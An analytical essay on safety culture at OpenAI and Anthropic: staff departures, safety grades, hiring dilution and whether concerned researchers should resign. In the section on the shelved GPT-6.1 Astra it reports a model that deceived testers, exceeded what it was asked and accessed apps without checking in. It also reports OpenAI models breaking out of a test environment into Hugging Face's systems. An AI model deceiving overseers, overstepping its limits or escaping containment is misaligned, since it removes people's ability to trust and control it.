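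Chen told staff that the July merger would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Critics answered that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Both can be true, since people who join a project early can influence many small choices without being able to stop it.

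If losing cautious staff made OpenAI less careful, its checks should have weakened after May 2024, and some did. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that testers who once had months to examine a model now had days. That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax some requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But greater competitive pressure than in 2023 could also have caused both changes, regardless of who was on its safety teams.

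The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the labs on safety. OpenAI's grade rose after the resignations, from D+ in December 2024 to C in the summer of 2025 and C+ that December. Anthropic went from C to C+ and stayed there. The panel relied heavily on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a lab could raise its grade by documenting more while testing less. Still, the grades don't support the idea that the resignations ruined safety work at OpenAI, or that Leike and his colleagues transformed it at Anthropic. They joined a lab that already shared their views, so any new habits they brought are hard to see. Anthropic plainly gained more people doing alignment research.

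A safety researcher's next job may not involve safety. Lilian Weng ran OpenAI's safety systems before Heidecke and then co-founded Thinking Machines. According to Axios, The Information reported in July 2026 that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves later AI.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, who had taken over safety systems when Heidecke left, said the model showed high levels of deception. It also went beyond what testers had asked it to do without checking with them. Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working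 without human help, which is when such behaviour does most damage.

A lab that had lost its safety culture would probably have released the model, or trained it until it passed the tests and said nothing. The decision also came two months after the merger that critics thought would leave the safety teams too weak to block a product. Jain's promotion resembles what happened at the German workplaces where an inventor had died and colleagues who already knew the work took it over.

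But most of the rules that stopped the model were new. In July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger runs for longer, restarting one on 28 August under stricter security. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, it had also begun requiring models to pass an alignment test before its own staff could use them. The accident and the public alarm explain these rules better than any tradition from 2023.

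OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, and the federal government was reviewing new models under a voluntary scheme. Keeping its staff was another reason. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of OpenAI's researchers would leave without a pause.

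Freedman's point matters for poaching because cautious researchers whom rivals want to hire can influence a lab without leaving it, since the lab knows they could. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful a collective threat to leave can be, although they used it to bring back a chief executive. Strong demand for researchers may therefore make a lab more careful if enough of the people it fears losing care about safety.

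Shelving the model set OpenAI back less than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier that month and two smaller models had followed. A better test of the culture would be a case where stopping meant losing the lead for half a year. The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it, which is a small sign that OpenAI didn't make the decision for publicity.

Within two weeks, former staff gave a different account of OpenAI. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of its launches, resigned and argued in the *Atlantic* that frontier labs need the rigour of a nuclear plant. He said that OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson later told NPR that the "culture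 is broken" (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired disputed their dismissals in an open letter and warned of a "chilling" effect on employees (Dent, 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

OpenAI enforced a rule in September, at moderate cost and under heavy scrutiny. But Robinson and the fired researchers were complaining about everyday habits of noticing and reporting danger. A test at the end of training cannot replace those habits, because somebody has to decide what to test for.

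### Hiring faster than newcomers can learn

Anthropic has the opposite problem from OpenAI. It keeps most of its people but hires so fast that newcomers may outnumber those who built the culture. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei had expressed concern about recruits who come for the money instead of the mission. The report is second-hand, but recruits did have a financial incentive to join. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and the prospect of equity was already drawing researchers from one lab to another.

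Suppose Anthropic's existing researchers average 80 on the invented caution scale and its recruits average 40. The research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so newcomers now make up about 60% of it. If nobody's views changed, the average would have fallen from 80 to about 56.

| What newcomers do | Average caution after a year |
|---|---|
| Keep their old habits | 56 |
| Close 70% of the gap to the average colleague, newcomers included | 63 |
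| Close 70% of the gap to the veterans | 73 |

The lab loses 7 points if newcomers learn from veterans and 17 if they learn mostly from one another. So it matters a lot whether each team has enough experienced people for newcomers to learn from, and a lab that doubles every year soon runs out of them. New hires may also make a team perform worse while it absorbs them, as new nurses did in the hospital study.

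The 40-point gap is a guess, and probably too wide, because some researchers who want to be rich are also cautious. Equity may matter more than the motives people arrive with, because it gives everyone who holds it, including veterans, a reason to prefer an early launch.

Anthropic's senior staff still seem worried. After Coxon resigned, Samuel Marks, who leads one of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Dilution of the safety culture would produce this pattern, but senior employees may also be more concerned because they know more about what the models can do. The pattern is mildly reassuring, since senior people make the decisions.

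### Should a worried researcher leave?

Coxon left, while Marks and Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, agreed with much of what he said but stayed. Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Their jobs explain part of the difference. Coxon trained models, so leaving slightly reduced the labour available to make models more powerful. The earlier estimate for ten researchers implies that losing one delays a lab by about a day, so the direct effect was trivial. Hubinger and Marks work on making models safe, and if they left, Anthropic would lose some of its caution along with their labour. Forum arguments about quitting tend to give both kinds of researcher the same advice.

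The effect of a safety lead's resignation depends largely on who replaces them. If the lead's objections would stop 10 of every 100 dangerous launches and a more compliant successor's would stop 5, resigning lets 5 more through at that lab. If the resignation also helps bring about a rule that stops one more in every 100 at each of five labs, the two effects cancel. Leaving can therefore be worth it even if the warning it sends has only a slight influence, provided that it reaches the whole industry.

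Whether warnings have that influence is uncertain. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but public resignations have been common since 2024 and no law has clearly come from one. Kokotajlo had a smaller but definite success. He was ready to give up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company dropped such terms weeks later, after the press reported them, which reduced the financial risk for the next person to speak.

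Those who favour staying say that an insider sees unreleased models and can object before a launch. The main counterexample is Leike's last months at OpenAI, when he could not get enough compute for his research even though the lab had publicly promised compute to the team he led. An insider whose objections no longer change anything gives up little by leaving, and by staying may make the lab seem more careful than it now is.

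A researcher who moves to a more careful lab, as Leike did, can continue the same work, perhaps with more support. But if people worried about safety all gather at one lab, the others lose their internal critics. That is worthwhile if the most careful lab leads the field and sets standards that the rest follow, but harmful if the greatest danger comes from whichever lab is least careful. Coxon also objected that Anthropic justified racing by the belief that no rival would be as responsible. Every cautious recruit makes that belief easier to hold.

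Some researchers leave the labs altogether. Kokotajlo went on to lead the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts lab staff read, and Brundage began working on independent auditing of AI companies. Both gave up access to unreleased models in return for the freedom to criticise every lab.

Staying and leaving may also work better together than either does alone. Nolan pointed out that earlier resignations had brought similar warnings, but Coxon's differed because key people still at the company publicly endorsed it. A lab can dismiss a former employee as out of date or bitter more easily than it can dismiss the person who runs its alignment research.
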